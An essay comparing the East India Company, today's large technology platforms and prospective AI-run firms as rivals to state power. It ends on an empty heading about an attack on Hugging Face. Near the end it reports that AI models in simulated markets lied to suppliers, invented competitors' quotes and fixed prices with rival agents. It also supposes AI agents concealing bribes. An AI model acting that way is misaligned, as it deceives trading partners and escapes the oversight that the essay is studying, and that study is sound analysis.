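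Historians use the term *company-state* for a chartered company that governs territory, collects taxes, runs courts and makes war. The East India Company's records are unusually full, which makes it a good case for testing whether a corporation can outgrow the charter that is supposed to limit it.

### How the Company gained a sovereign's powers

The Company eventually acquired a mint, as well as the courts, army and power to tax that Hobbes thought no sovereign could safely give away. Most of the dates below come from *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022), which draws on the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders.

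| Date | What the Company gained | Who granted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | Power to make laws and punish offenders, within the limits of English law | Elizabeth I |
| 1661 | Its own soldiers and warships, and power to make peace with non-Christian rulers | Charles II |
| Late 1660s | Bombay, including "Sovereignty" over the port and island | Charles II |
| 1677 | A mint | Charles II |
| 1683 | Courts that could seize the ships of unlicensed English traders | Charles II |
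| 1717 | Wide trading privileges in Bengal | The Mughal emperor Farrukhsiyar |
| 1765 | The right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa | The Mughal emperor Shah Alam II |

The army came ten years after *Leviathan*, so Hobbes was not describing a company as powerful as this one became.

In 1682 the Company had the Admiralty stop a ship in the Thames because its owner, Thomas Sandys, planned to trade in Asia without a licence. Sandys replied that the Company's monopoly was void. His lawyers added that its powers had made it "a sort of republic for the management of trade". The court decided for the Company, reasoning that the king controlled this trade and could end it by declaring war. Hobbes would have approved of that reasoning. But the judgment also cited the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius for the idea that long possession can create a right, which might be very useful to a company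 with an old charter.

The Company also drew authority from the Mughal emperor and other Asian rulers, who granted it the right to hold forts, mints and courts in India. The directors told their agents to obtain such grants in the Company's name, not the English nation's. Hobbes held that a foreign ruler's commission had no public standing in England, but the Company did most of its business in places where such a commission did have standing. Pettigrew (2015), in *Corporate Constitutionalism and the Dialogue between the Global and Local*, argues that this source of authority gave companies an advantage over kings. Charles II acquired Tangier and Bombay at about the same time. He kept Tangier, and the venture failed partly because a king could not easily pay tribute to the ruler of Morocco. The Company, which took over Bombay, was free to defer to any ruler it needed to.

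### The conquest of Bengal

In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive, one of its officers, retook the town and in June 1757 beat the nawab at Plassey with about three thousand men. Clive had made a secret agreement with one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, whom the Company then put on the throne. In 1764 the Company defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies at Buxar. The next year the emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's revenue, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year.

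Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company ruled twenty million people, received between five and six million pounds a year and had an army of fifty thousand. He was praising his own conquests, and Srivastava elsewhere puts the number of new taxpayers at ten million. But even if Clive exaggerated a good deal, the Company's revenue was now comparable to a European state's. The British government was collecting about £11 million a year.

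In Bengal the Company used soldiers to gain control of tax revenue and then spent the revenue on more soldiers, so its power no longer depended on how much tea and cloth it sold.

The Mughal emperor's position best fits Hobbes's warnings. His predecessors had let a foreign corporation build forts and judge people, and in 1765 he gave it the revenue of his richest province. In Hobbes's terms, he had farmed out a tax to a corporation with its own army. Within eight years the Company stopped paying him. He had little choice about the grant, though, since he had just lost a war to the Company and his empire had been breaking up for decades.

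### Whether the Company governed from the start

Stern (2011) argues in *The Company-State* that the East India Company was a governing body from the beginning. It ruled its employees, settlers and towns much as boroughs and universities ruled their own members, so a governing corporation need not have seemed strange in the seventeenth century. Historians had long treated the Company as a trading firm that began ruling only after Plassey in 1757, because officers months away from London won wars that the directors had not planned.

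Peers (2012) finds the book persuasive and cites some of its evidence. In 1687 the Company gave Madras a mayor and twelve aldermen, on the model of Plymouth. Its officials there decided who could carry an umbrella. By the end of the 1680s it had put down a rebellion in Bombay and was at war with both Siam and the nawab of Bengal. In 1689 the directors wrote to Bombay that more revenue "must make us a nation in India". In 1715 the Company sent an embassy to the emperor, with presents worth 200,000 rupees, to ask for lower customs duties but also for the right to mint coins at Bombay and to punish Mughal subjects who committed crimes in its settlements.

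Letters like these are the right evidence for Stern's view because they record what the directors thought they were doing. If almost all the letters before 1757 had been about prices and cargoes, and had treated forts as an expense of trade, his argument would be hard to defend. The older view would gain support from other records, such as ledgers showing that trade paid for nearly everything before 1765 and taxes did afterwards, army lists that were short until Plassey and then grew much longer, and orders against conquest that officers in India ignored.

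Some of this evidence exists too. In 1750 the Company held little more than a string of ports, and in the 1760s the directors told their officers not to expand beyond Bengal. The wars of the 1680s are evidence for both sides. They show that the directors wanted territory and revenue seventy years before Plassey. But the Company lost to the Mughals and had to ask for the emperor's pardon, so it remained a minor power as long as its neighbours were strong.

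Stern seems right about what kind of body the Company was, and the older historians about how abruptly its power grew. Stern's finding is more troubling for anyone worried about corporations. The Company already had courts, soldiers and an interest in taxes, so when its neighbours weakened it could become an empire without a new purpose or charter.

Srivastava also concludes that the Company's directors came to see their power as their own, and no longer as delegated to them. Part of her evidence is that in 1698 they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against a rival company, but in 1772 they spoke only of rights. She also counted how often sovereignty came up at directors' meetings between 1750 and 1775, and found that it came up most in 1773.

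This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Parliament was trying to take control of the Company in 1773, and any company would talk a great deal about its rights in that situation. The directors also claimed "the benefit of the Law of the Land", as a subject would when pleading with a sovereign. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal for the Company from 1772, is a better example. He held that the Company's sovereignty over Benares, which a neighbouring ruler had ceded to it, rested on Mughal law and not on any Act of Parliament. That was a real claim to independence, though he made it as an official whom Parliament could, and later did, put on trial.

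### Why London did not dissolve it sooner

Parliament tried to replace the Company in 1698 by authorising a rival, whose subscribers lent the government £2 million. The old Company bought £315,000 of the rival's stock, and the two merged in 1709. By then the government had borrowed £3.2 million from the two companies, which it would have had to repay if it closed the merged company.

The English state could be much harsher with a company it needed less. The Royal African Company, which held a monopoly over England's trade with West Africa, including the slave trade, had similar courts for seizing ships. In 1689 an unlicensed trader challenged a seizure, and the Chief Justice ruled that such courts could not restrict an Englishman's right to trade. In 1698 Parliament opened the African trade to anyone who paid a fee. Pettigrew explains the difference largely by what each company had overseas.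 The African Company had never secured a strong position on the coast, where African merchants preferred to deal with many buyers, whereas the East India Company had settlements and Indian trading partners.

After the Company took Bengal, the money it brought the government continued to protect it. Some members of Parliament argued in 1767 that the new territory belonged to the Crown. The Company agreed to pay £400,000 a year, and the government dropped the question. By the early nineteenth century, the government also drew about a tenth of its income from the duty on tea from China, which only the Company could lawfully import.

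Many members of Parliament owned the Company's stock, and others wanted posts in India for their sons. Srivastava reports that the directors used these connections in 1773, when the prime minister, Lord North, again avoided settling who owned Bengal. North also left the monopoly alone, because it was the main way to bring Indian revenue to Britain.

Distance helped the Company. Exchanging letters with India took about ten months, so a government that abolished the Company would have had to find its own officials and trust them to fight wars without instructions. The Company also seemed less threatening from so far away. Srivastava quotes a complaint from the early 1800s that such a wealthy body would endanger "the stability of the state" if its wealth were closer.

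Hobbes expected a great corporation to threaten the state by rivalling it. The East India Company survived instead because the government owed it money and many legislators owned its shares. As long as closing the Company would be expensive for the people who had to vote on it, it did not need the power to resist Parliament.

### How Parliament took control

By 1772, war, corruption and falling tea sales had left the Company unable to pay the £400,000, and it needed a rescue of about £1.5 million. Parliament attached conditions, and the directors protested that these would "annihilate" the Company's powers.

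The Act of 1773 named Hastings governor-general and gave him four councillors, who could outvote him. It also set up a court in Calcutta whose judges the Crown appointed, and required the directors to show ministers their letters about war and revenue. Three of the councillors came from England and regularly outvoted Hastings until one of them died in 1776. But the Company could still protect its governor. When Parliament asked for his removal in 1782, the Company agreed, then changed its mind because he was winning a war.

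The Act of 1784 dealt with this weakness. Six commissioners, answerable to Parliament, would supervise everything the Company did in government and war, and the Crown could recall Company officials. The Company kept its trade and most of its appointments. The Act also forbade "schemes of conquest", but over the next thirty-five years the Company conquered Mysore and the Marathas, often under governors-general whom ministers had chosen.

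In 1813 Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India and declared the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over the Company's territory. In 1833 it made the Company give up trade, leaving it only to govern. That year the politician Thomas Macaulay remarked how strange it was that a society of traders should have a larger army and revenue than the British government directly managed. In 1857 most of the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and a widespread rebellion followed. The next year Parliament transferred the territory, the army and the officials to the Crown. Raianu (2025) notes that Stern's account also ends with a centralising state taking control of the empire in the nineteenth century.

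The Company petitioned against the transfer but did not fight it. Some of its European soldiers objected that nobody had asked whether they wanted to serve the Crown, and about ten thousand took their discharge and went home.

A sovereign in Hobbes's sense would have resisted, and judging by the numbers, the Company might have seemed able to do so. But its directors, shareholders and warehouses were in London, where Parliament could reach them, and most of its officers hoped to retire to Britain. It also relied on the Royal Navy. Peers writes that the Company had already given up some of its autonomy in the 1690s because it needed the Admiralty's help against pirates and rivals. The founders of Massachusetts, by contrast, took their charter across the Atlantic and settled there, and their descendants did rebel.

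The Company's power therefore outgrew its charter, though the charter still bound it in law. The charter's wording seems to have done little to restrain it. The Company stayed subordinate because the people who ran it, and most of what they cared about, remained within Parliament's reach.

### The Dutch company

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, was closer to its government from the start. The States General, the assembly of the Dutch Republic, let it build forts, raise troops and make treaties in the Republic's name. Its directors came largely from the merchant families who governed the Dutch cities, so its owners and supervisors were often the same people. The English directors envied the result, and in 1691 they cited the revenue that enabled the Dutch to secure "their soveraigne state in India".

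This closeness did not make the Dutch company gentler. In 1621 its forces killed, enslaved or drove out nearly all the people of the Banda Islands to control the supply of nutmeg. The closeness also did not keep the company solvent after a disastrous war with Britain in the 1780s. A new Dutch government took over its management in 1796 and let the charter lapse at the end of 1799, which left the state with both the colonies and the debts. The English company ended in better financial condition because it had a large Indian revenue to draw on.

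### Who bore the danger

Hobbes compared corporations to worms inside the body they harm, but the East India Company grew mostly outside the state that had chartered it and displaced Indian states. Britain suffered to some extent. The rescue of 1773 came with a law to help the Company sell its surplus tea in America, which led to the Boston Tea Party. This harm was minor compared with what happened in Bengal, where a famine began in 1769. Hastings estimated that at least a third of the people had died, and told the directors that collectors had kept the revenue up by force.

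Adam Smith explained in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) why a trading company would govern badly. A sovereign's income rises with the wealth of his country, so he has a reason to let it prosper. Merchants want to buy cheaply in that country and keep competitors out, and Smith thought the Company had, by "a strange absurdity", treated ruling as an appendix to trading. Its officials wanted to make a fortune and leave. This is also an answer to Hobbes, who trusted a monarch partly because a king cannot be rich if his subjects are poor, since the Company's shareholders could be rich, at least for a while, even if the people it ruled were poor.

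Edmund Burke at first defended the Company's charter against ministers, but by 1783 he argued that Magna Carta restrained power, while the Company's was "a charter to establish monopoly, and to create power". Five years later he opened the prosecution of Hastings before the House of Lords, calling the Company "a state in the disguise of a merchant". He thought the Company held its authority over India only in trust from Britain, and had to answer to Britain for how it used it. The Lords acquitted Hastings after a seven-year trial, but the trial established that the Company's conduct in India was a matter for Parliament.

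Hobbes's rules for companies protect the sovereign, the members and their creditors, but give no remedy to foreigners whom a company conquers, such as the people of Bengal. In *Leviathan*, he describes an assembly's rule over people who did not choose it as a monarchy of one people over another. That description fits the Company's government well, and the Crown's after 1858 about equally well. India also bore the cost of ending the Company. Under the settlement of 1833, shareholders received a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year out of Indian taxes until 1874, sixteen years after the Company had ceased to govern.

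## Whether technology platforms now do the work of sovereigns

The East India Company had an army and collected taxes, but Parliament could still take away its empire because the company's directors and property were in London. Some writers think states find today's largest technology companies harder to control, even though these companies have no army and no power to tax. The companies run and write the rules for *platforms*, which are services such as social networks, app stores and satellite links that other people use to talk, trade and work.

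### Bremmer's technopolar claim

Ian Bremmer, head of the political risk firm Eurasia Group, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2021 that the world was becoming "technopolar", with a few technology companies rivalling states for influence. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, a summary of that article, he says these companies hold sovereignty over digital space because they created it and set its rules. His main example is their response to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Without being told to by any government, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, payment companies cut him off, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network the rioters had used.

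Bremmer grants that the East India Company was powerful too, but says such companies worked through governments that stayed at least nominally in charge. This underrates the independence of the Company, whose officers conquered Bengal when the nearest minister was months away by ship.

Bremmer also states the main objection to his view, which is that corporations are "state creations" whose servers, staff and money sit on territory that states control. Stephen Walt, a Harvard professor of international relations, pressed this objection in a reply excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). Walt notes that governments gave companies limited liability and legal personhood, and that the Chinese company Huawei ran short of chips because a government blocked the sales. He adds that states still decide when and whom to fight.

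In 2025 Bremmer revised his argument. *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* describes states reasserting their power through export bans and industrial policy, while some technology leaders gave up on escaping the state and tried to capture it. He cites the nearly $300 million that Elon Musk spent helping Trump return to power, and fears a "hybrid Leviathan" in which public institutions serve a small technology elite. Bremmer thereby concedes a good deal to Walt, because people who want to capture the state must think its power is worth having. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* describes the reverse, in which states capture companies whose technology has become critical.

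Under Hobbes's classification of the sovereign's powers, a company that judges disputes or interferes in war should worry people more than one that issues a currency. It also matters whether the company has the state's permission. A private mint working under licence is a contractor, and it becomes a rival only if it keeps making coins after the state has told it to stop.

### Facebook's attempt to issue a currency

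Facebook announced a digital currency called Libra on 18 June 2019, with 27 partners including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. An association in Geneva would issue the coins and back them with bank deposits and government bonds in several currencies. Facebook had more than two billion users, so in principle more people could have used Libra than any national currency.

Governments reacted within hours. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, said Libra must not become a sovereign currency, and by September he was promising to keep it out of Europe. In October two US senators warned Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe that joining would bring closer scrutiny of all their payment business. All three withdrew that week. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, then told Congress that the company would not launch Libra anywhere until US regulators approved it.

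The association retreated in stages. It proposed coins tied to single national currencies and renamed the project Diem. In 2021 it turned from Swiss regulators to American ones, according to Central Banking's *Diem confirms sale of stablecoin technology*. In January 2022 it sold its assets to Silvergate, a Californian bank, for cash and shares that Silvergate (2022) valued at $182 million. Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey, said a senior regulator had called it the best-designed project of its kind the US government had seen. But DW also quotes him as saying talks with federal regulators had made clear the project "could not move ahead".

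David Marcus, who had led Facebook's Libra digital currency project, wrote in 2024 that the regulators had run out of legal objections and killed it by pressuring banks. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Whether or not he was right, the state stopped the project without a court ruling or a new law.

Hobbes thought a sovereign could give up the power to coin money, yet states fought hard over that power when Facebook proposed its digital currency, Libra. He was thinking of silver coins, whose value came largely from the metal, so whoever struck them gained little control over anything else. A modern government can create money to rescue its banks or pay for a war, which is closer to raising money, a power Hobbes said a sovereign must keep. Libra's first design had its own unit of value, and it would have competed with this power if enough people had begun to save and set prices in Libra.

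Congress has since allowed a more restricted version. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025, covers *stablecoins*, privately issued digital coins that hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The OCC, a bank regulator, published its rules under the Act on 21 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule*, an issuer generally needs prior approval, must hold reserves worth at least as much as its coins, and generally must redeem coins within two business days. Issuing such coins without federal or state authorisation will be unlawful from 18 January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

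The Act is stricter with companies like Facebook, now Meta. Zelcore (2026), a company that makes digital wallets, points to a clause that bars publicly traded companies outside finance from issuing stablecoins unless a committee agrees unanimously. Its members are the Treasury secretary and the heads of two financial regulators, so any one of them can keep Meta out. The clause doesn't cover privately held companies, however large.

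A licensed issuer with $10 billion of coins outstanding and reserves that yield 4 per cent would still earn $400 million a year, and the Act forbids it to pay holders interest. Banks worry that other companies will pay holders rewards instead and draw away bank deposits. According to The Block's *First out the gate* (2026), the OCC dropped a proposal to presume that certain arrangements of this kind were unlawful, and will judge them case by case.

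Under this law, private companies issue the coins, while the state sets the unit and decides who may issue them. This is very close to what Hobbes thought harmless. One of the Act's stated purposes is to strengthen the dollar. The Korea Times' *The tech brotherhood wants sovereignty* (2026) still counts Zuckerberg's attempt as evidence that technology leaders want to replace the state. That may be what he wanted, but the attempt is poor evidence that he could have succeeded.

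### Meta's private court

Meta also judges disputes, on a far larger scale than any state's courts. It said in January 2025 that it had been removing millions of posts a day, and that one or two in ten removals may have been mistakes. That would be at least 200,000 mistakes a day. Software and paid moderators make nearly all these decisions.

Above them is the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in October 2020. Its members are lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians. Meta funds it through a trust so that the company can't simply withdraw the money after an unwelcome ruling.

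A user who loses an appeal to Meta has 15 days to ask the Oversight Board to take the case. Meta can refer cases too. A committee of board members picks a few that raise wider questions, and a panel of five decides each one, with at least one member from the region concerned. The panel reviews Meta's decision under the company's own rules and international human rights standards. A majority of the whole board must approve the result before publication.

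Meta's Oversight Board received more than a million appeals by the end of 2021 and published 20 decisions that year, overturning Meta's decision in 14 of them. A user who appealed therefore had roughly one chance in 50,000 of getting a ruling, though a ruling can affect many people who never appealed.

Meta has agreed to obey the Oversight Board's ruling on a particular post within seven days, unless doing so would break the law, and to treat identical posts the same way where it can. It has not agreed to follow the board's policy advice, only to respond to it publicly within 60 days. For example, the board ruled in 2023 on a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It told Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

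The board's best-known case (2021-001-FB-FBR) concerned Facebook's indefinite suspension of Trump on 7 January 2021. Facebook asked the board to review the suspension two weeks later. The board put 46 questions to the company, which refused to answer seven, including some about whether Facebook's own design had contributed to the violence. On 5 May the board ruled that Facebook had been right to suspend Trump but wrong to do so indefinitely, because its rules contained no such penalty, and gave the company six months to choose a proper one. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and let Trump back in early 2023.

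Meta's Oversight Board resembles the disciplinary committee of a very large club. It can't make Meta hand over evidence, as a court usually can with a defendant, and it has sent a case back for Meta to choose the penalty. Users can still sue Meta in the public courts, a right Hobbes required for members of a corporation, but they seldom win because American law gives platforms wide freedom over what they publish.

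Trump sued Meta for suspending his accounts. Many lawyers thought his claim weak, and no court had ruled in his favour, but Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle it in January 2025, just after he became president again. Meta's Oversight Board had upheld the suspension, so the settlement suggests that Meta valued its relations with the state well above the board's judgment.

European states have been more willing to supervise this kind of judging. In July 2021 Germany's highest civil court held that Facebook could not remove posts for breaking its rules without telling the users and letting them reply. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators can certify private bodies to hear users' complaints against platforms, and users can still go to the ordinary courts. Meta does more judging than any borough court did, but it does so with the state's permission, and it has changed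 its procedures when states required it.

### What SpaceX did in Ukraine

The view that nothing important has changed is hardest to defend in the case of war. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled a satellite network that the Ukrainian army relied on. Two days later the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov publicly asked for help from Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink. Starlink provides internet service from thousands of satellites to small dishes on the ground. Musk replied within hours that the service was on, and the first dishes arrived on 28 February. The US government, Poland and others paid for many of the later dishes.

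Two later episodes are often confused. In the first, Ukraine asked Musk to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014, so that it could guide explosive sea drones against the Russian fleet there. Musk refused because he feared escalation. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered existing coverage switched off, but corrected himself in September 2023 to say that the coverage had not been on. Bremmer gives the corrected account and adds that even the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind.

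The second episode is more serious but disputed. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage in an area that included parts of the Kherson region during Ukraine's counteroffensive in late September 2022. According to the report, staff deactivated at least a hundred dishes, drones lost their connections, and a Ukrainian attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav stalled. Ukraine recaptured the town later that autumn. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and Musk had earlier said he would never turn the service off. Because the sources are anonymous, the Crimean refusal, which Musk admits, is safer evidence.

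Armies have always relied on private suppliers, but the owner of a satellite network can cut off one district within minutes. A shell factory can refuse an order too, but soldiers feel the loss over weeks, and the factory can't choose which battle they fire the shells in. A network owner who decides according to whether he approves of an operation is doing part of a general's job, without answering to the sovereign as Hobbes's generals had to. In 2022, Musk could stop an attack on the fleet from going ahead in the form Ukraine's president wanted, even though the president had the power to order it.

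Musk did not defy his own government. In September 2023 he said that he would have turned on the coverage if President Biden had directed him to, but that no such order came. This is consistent with Bremmer's remark about the Pentagon, because officials can ask for something without the president ordering it. American law lets a president require companies to give priority to defence contracts. In Hobbes's terms, SpaceX was a subject acting where its sovereign had given no command. Ukraine's government was in a different position, because it had no authority over the company.

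States then bought more control. In September 2022 SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Starlink service in Ukraine, which CNN reported would be nearly $400 million over the next year. Musk withdrew the request after it became public. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had limited Ukraine's use of Starlink to guide drones. That June the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine. It also buys Starshield, a military version of the network. More broadly, Chatham House cites an estimate of $53 billion for the contracts that the Pentagon signed with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022.

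A contract gives the buyer a right to Starlink's service, but Ukraine still doesn't own the satellites. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Kyiv for a deal on minerals. Musk denied the report. If it is right, Ukraine had come to depend on the American government as well as on Musk, and the government was using the company's power for its own ends.

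By 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX were making some of these decisions together. Russian troops had obtained dishes through smugglers and were mounting them on drones. In February SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry, which Fedorov now ran, introduced a list of approved dishes. SpaceX cut off the others, which badly disrupted Russian units. Ukraine could decide which dishes went on the list, but it still depended on SpaceX to enforce it.

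The United States has also learned how much it needs SpaceX. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that he would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but took this back within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then reviewed the contracts and found most of them vital to the Pentagon and NASA. Neither man carried out his threat. The East India Company had also been protected because it would have been expensive to close.

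### When states gave orders

China's government acted against a platform in autumn 2020. Ant Group, an affiliate of the retailer Alibaba, ran a payment service with about a billion users and arranged loans for many of them. It was about to sell shares worth more than $34 billion, in what would have been the largest listing ever. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, said in a speech that China's banks had a pawnshop mentality. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start.

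Ant did not resist but reorganised itself under the central bank's supervision, and Ma gave up control in January 2023. Jagannathan (2026), in *Techno-feudal giants worldwide have upended the state-corporation balance*, writes that China sent Ma a harsh message but did not let Alibaba wither. Hobbes had warned about popular men whose designs nobody knows, and the Chinese government curbed Ma's power while keeping the companies.

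Musk resisted more strongly in Brazil. In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, ordered Musk's social network X to block accounts that the judge said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. Musk called this censorship and closed X's Brazilian office. Brazilian law required the company to have a local representative, and when it missed a deadline to name one, Moraes suspended X nationwide on 30 August. He also threatened to fine people who accessed it by other means.

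Starlink, which sold internet access in Brazil, was harder to police because its signals come from satellites. It told the regulator that it would not block X until the court released Starlink's bank accounts, which Moraes had frozen to cover X's fines. The regulator could have withdrawn its licence, and Starlink agreed to block X within days. X then blocked the user accounts the court had ordered it to block, named a representative and paid about $5 million in fines. The court let it return on 8 October.

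Brazil won because X and Starlink had money, customers and a licence there, so Moraes could enforce his orders without controlling the satellites. But a state can win such a dispute even if its order is a bad one. Brazilians who thought Moraes was silencing the opposition had little reason to welcome his victory. Lawfare's review of law professor Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires* notes that companies that praise civil liberties have also given in to authoritarian governments' demands for censorship and surveillance.

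### Why smaller states do worse

A company will usually obey an expensive law to stay in a country where it earns $5 billion a year, but it may prefer to leave one where it earns $20 million, especially if obeying would encourage other countries to pass the same law. Brazil, which has more than 200 million people, has had more success in getting platforms to obey its laws than some middle-sized and poorer countries.

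| Country | What the government wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2021 | Platforms to pay for news | Facebook removed news for about a week, and restored it after the government agreed to soften the law |
| Canada, 2023 | Platforms to pay for news | Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram and was still blocking it two years later, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year |
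| Nepal, 2025 | Platforms to register with the state | The government blocked 26 services, deadly protests broke out, and it lifted the ban before the prime minister resigned |

Meta broke no law by blocking news in Canada, because the law applied only to platforms that carried it. Canada kept its authority but failed to get what it wanted from Meta. In Nepal the companies hardly had to act. The social media ban was only one cause of the government's fall, since protesters were also angry about corruption and police killed 19 people on the first day of protests. But the ban cut people off from services they used to do business, organise and talk to relatives abroad, and many of them blamed their own government.

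A service that one state has safely licensed can still weaken another. If people in a country with high inflation move their savings into dollar stablecoins, their government finds it harder to borrow from its own banks or control its currency. That government can't revoke the issuer's American licence, so the GENIUS Act makes private coinage safe mainly for the United States.

In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Newman (2026) argues that private companies are writing the rules of the AI era while middle powers look for influence. The evidence from older platforms partly supports her. The United States and China have rarely lost a direct confrontation with a company based in their own territory, and Brazil won one against a foreign company. But for Ukraine in 2022, and for many smaller countries since, the company that mattered was based abroad, and only a foreign government could command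 it.

Smaller states can try to build a shared service of their own. In December 2024 the EU signed contracts for IRIS², a network of about 290 satellites meant to give European governments secure communications in the early 2030s. By comparison, SpaceX had launched at least 10,000 Starlink satellites by the end of 2025.

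## Whether firms run by AI could match or exceed states

The East India Company, Meta and SpaceX all needed people to carry out their decisions. If Reuters's disputed report is right, Musk could cut Starlink coverage around Kherson only because an engineer did as he asked. An *AI-run firm*, in which AI systems make most operating decisions with few or no humans involved, might not need an engineer to comply. Some writers fear that states will be unable to control such firms.

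### How employees restrain a company

Suppose a trading company decides to bribe customs officers. A clerk has to hide the payments and a captain has to land the goods, and either could refuse, resign or tell a judge. If forty people know about the scheme and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. If only three people know, the chance is about 6 per cent.

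Hobbes's controls on corporations also depend on people. He wanted dissenters to record their protests, and those who had voted for an unlawful act to pay the fine. In an AI-run firm nobody votes or protests, so a fine falls only on the owners. The state can still dissolve the firm, but an insider is less likely to tell it that it should.

Forty AI *agents* (systems that can act on their own, for example by sending emails or spending money) will tend to behave more alike than forty clerks if they are copies of one model. A model that hides one bribe will probably hide them all, but if its developer has trained it to refuse, the company could lose its whole workforce at once. Agents also usually leave written records, which investigators can read if the company keeps them and hands them over. So replacing people with AI weakens this check only if the model is more obedient than the people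 were, or if nobody outside the firm can see the records.

AI-run firms could also grow much faster. The East India Company had to recruit soldiers and ship them to India, and thousands left when they disliked their new employer. An AI-run firm could rent more computers and start another thousand agents the same afternoon.

Hobbes's ban on needlessly large private retinues suggests a limit on AI firms, although he meant armed servants and the comparison to AI is new. A firm whose lawful business needs thirty agents, but which has enough computing power for three thousand, resembles his landowner with too many servants. The rule would be hard to enforce because agents can switch from answering customers to probing a rival's network without changing in number, and a firm may have good reason to keep spare capacity for a busy season.

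### Trials of AI shopkeepers

Several small businesses have tested how well AI can manage. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that studies AI safety, helped run all those in the table.

| Business | AI model in charge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Office shop at Anthropic, about a month in spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money |
| The same business, expanded to three cities, later in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Weeks with losses became rare |
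| Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique, from April 2026 | Claude, as an agent called Luna | Down $62,000 after four months |
| Andon Café, Stockholm, from April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, later replaced by a GPT model | Lost about $6,000 before fixed costs under Gemini |

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first trial. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the office messaging system, while Andon's staff filled the shelves. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that it could have bought for $15.

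Anthropic then used newer models and made the shopkeeper look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The results improved, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), though a human still had to check purchases. Anthropic also made another AI agent chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

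At one point both agents were ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered in January. They cancelled the deal when an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The agents had been ignorant of the law rather than defiant, but the business stayed within it only because a person happened to be watching.

At Andon Market, an AI called Luna received $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. Luna hired the staff but failed to schedule anyone for the opening day. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Andon's founders signed the lease and helped with permits, and Andon legally employs the staff. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, therefore overstates the AI's independence when he describes such businesses as having no human "decision-makers", as Fortune (2026) reports.

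Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on New York Times reporting, says Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. The rent is $7,500 a month, so if it comes out of Luna's account, it makes up about half of the $62,000 loss.

In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. According to the commentator Alex Goryachev, a member of Andon's staff told Luna to search its own guidelines and reconsider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out.

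The Stockholm café spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000 while Gemini ran it, according to an Andon post included in a talk by Petersson (AI Engineer, 2026). Futurism reports that the purchases included thousands of rubber gloves for a handful of staff.

These trials are weak evidence about what AI managers could eventually do. No human ran a matching shop for comparison, and plenty of new boutiques lose money. The businesses were also tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines with a little over $14,000 in total sales. But the trials are good evidence that in 2026 people still had to rescue AI managers from fairly ordinary mistakes.

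Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that in Andon's simulated markets, Claude models lied to suppliers, invented competitors' quotes and agreed prices with rival agents far more often than other leading models did. One of them, Mythos, made a competitor depend on it for wholesale goods and could then dictate that competitor's prices. It was moving towards what Hobbes called a double monopoly, without a charter. However, GPT-5.5 won its round simply by charging less, so the behaviour may depend more on how a developer trains a model than on AI as such.

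### AI research and the attack on Hugging Face

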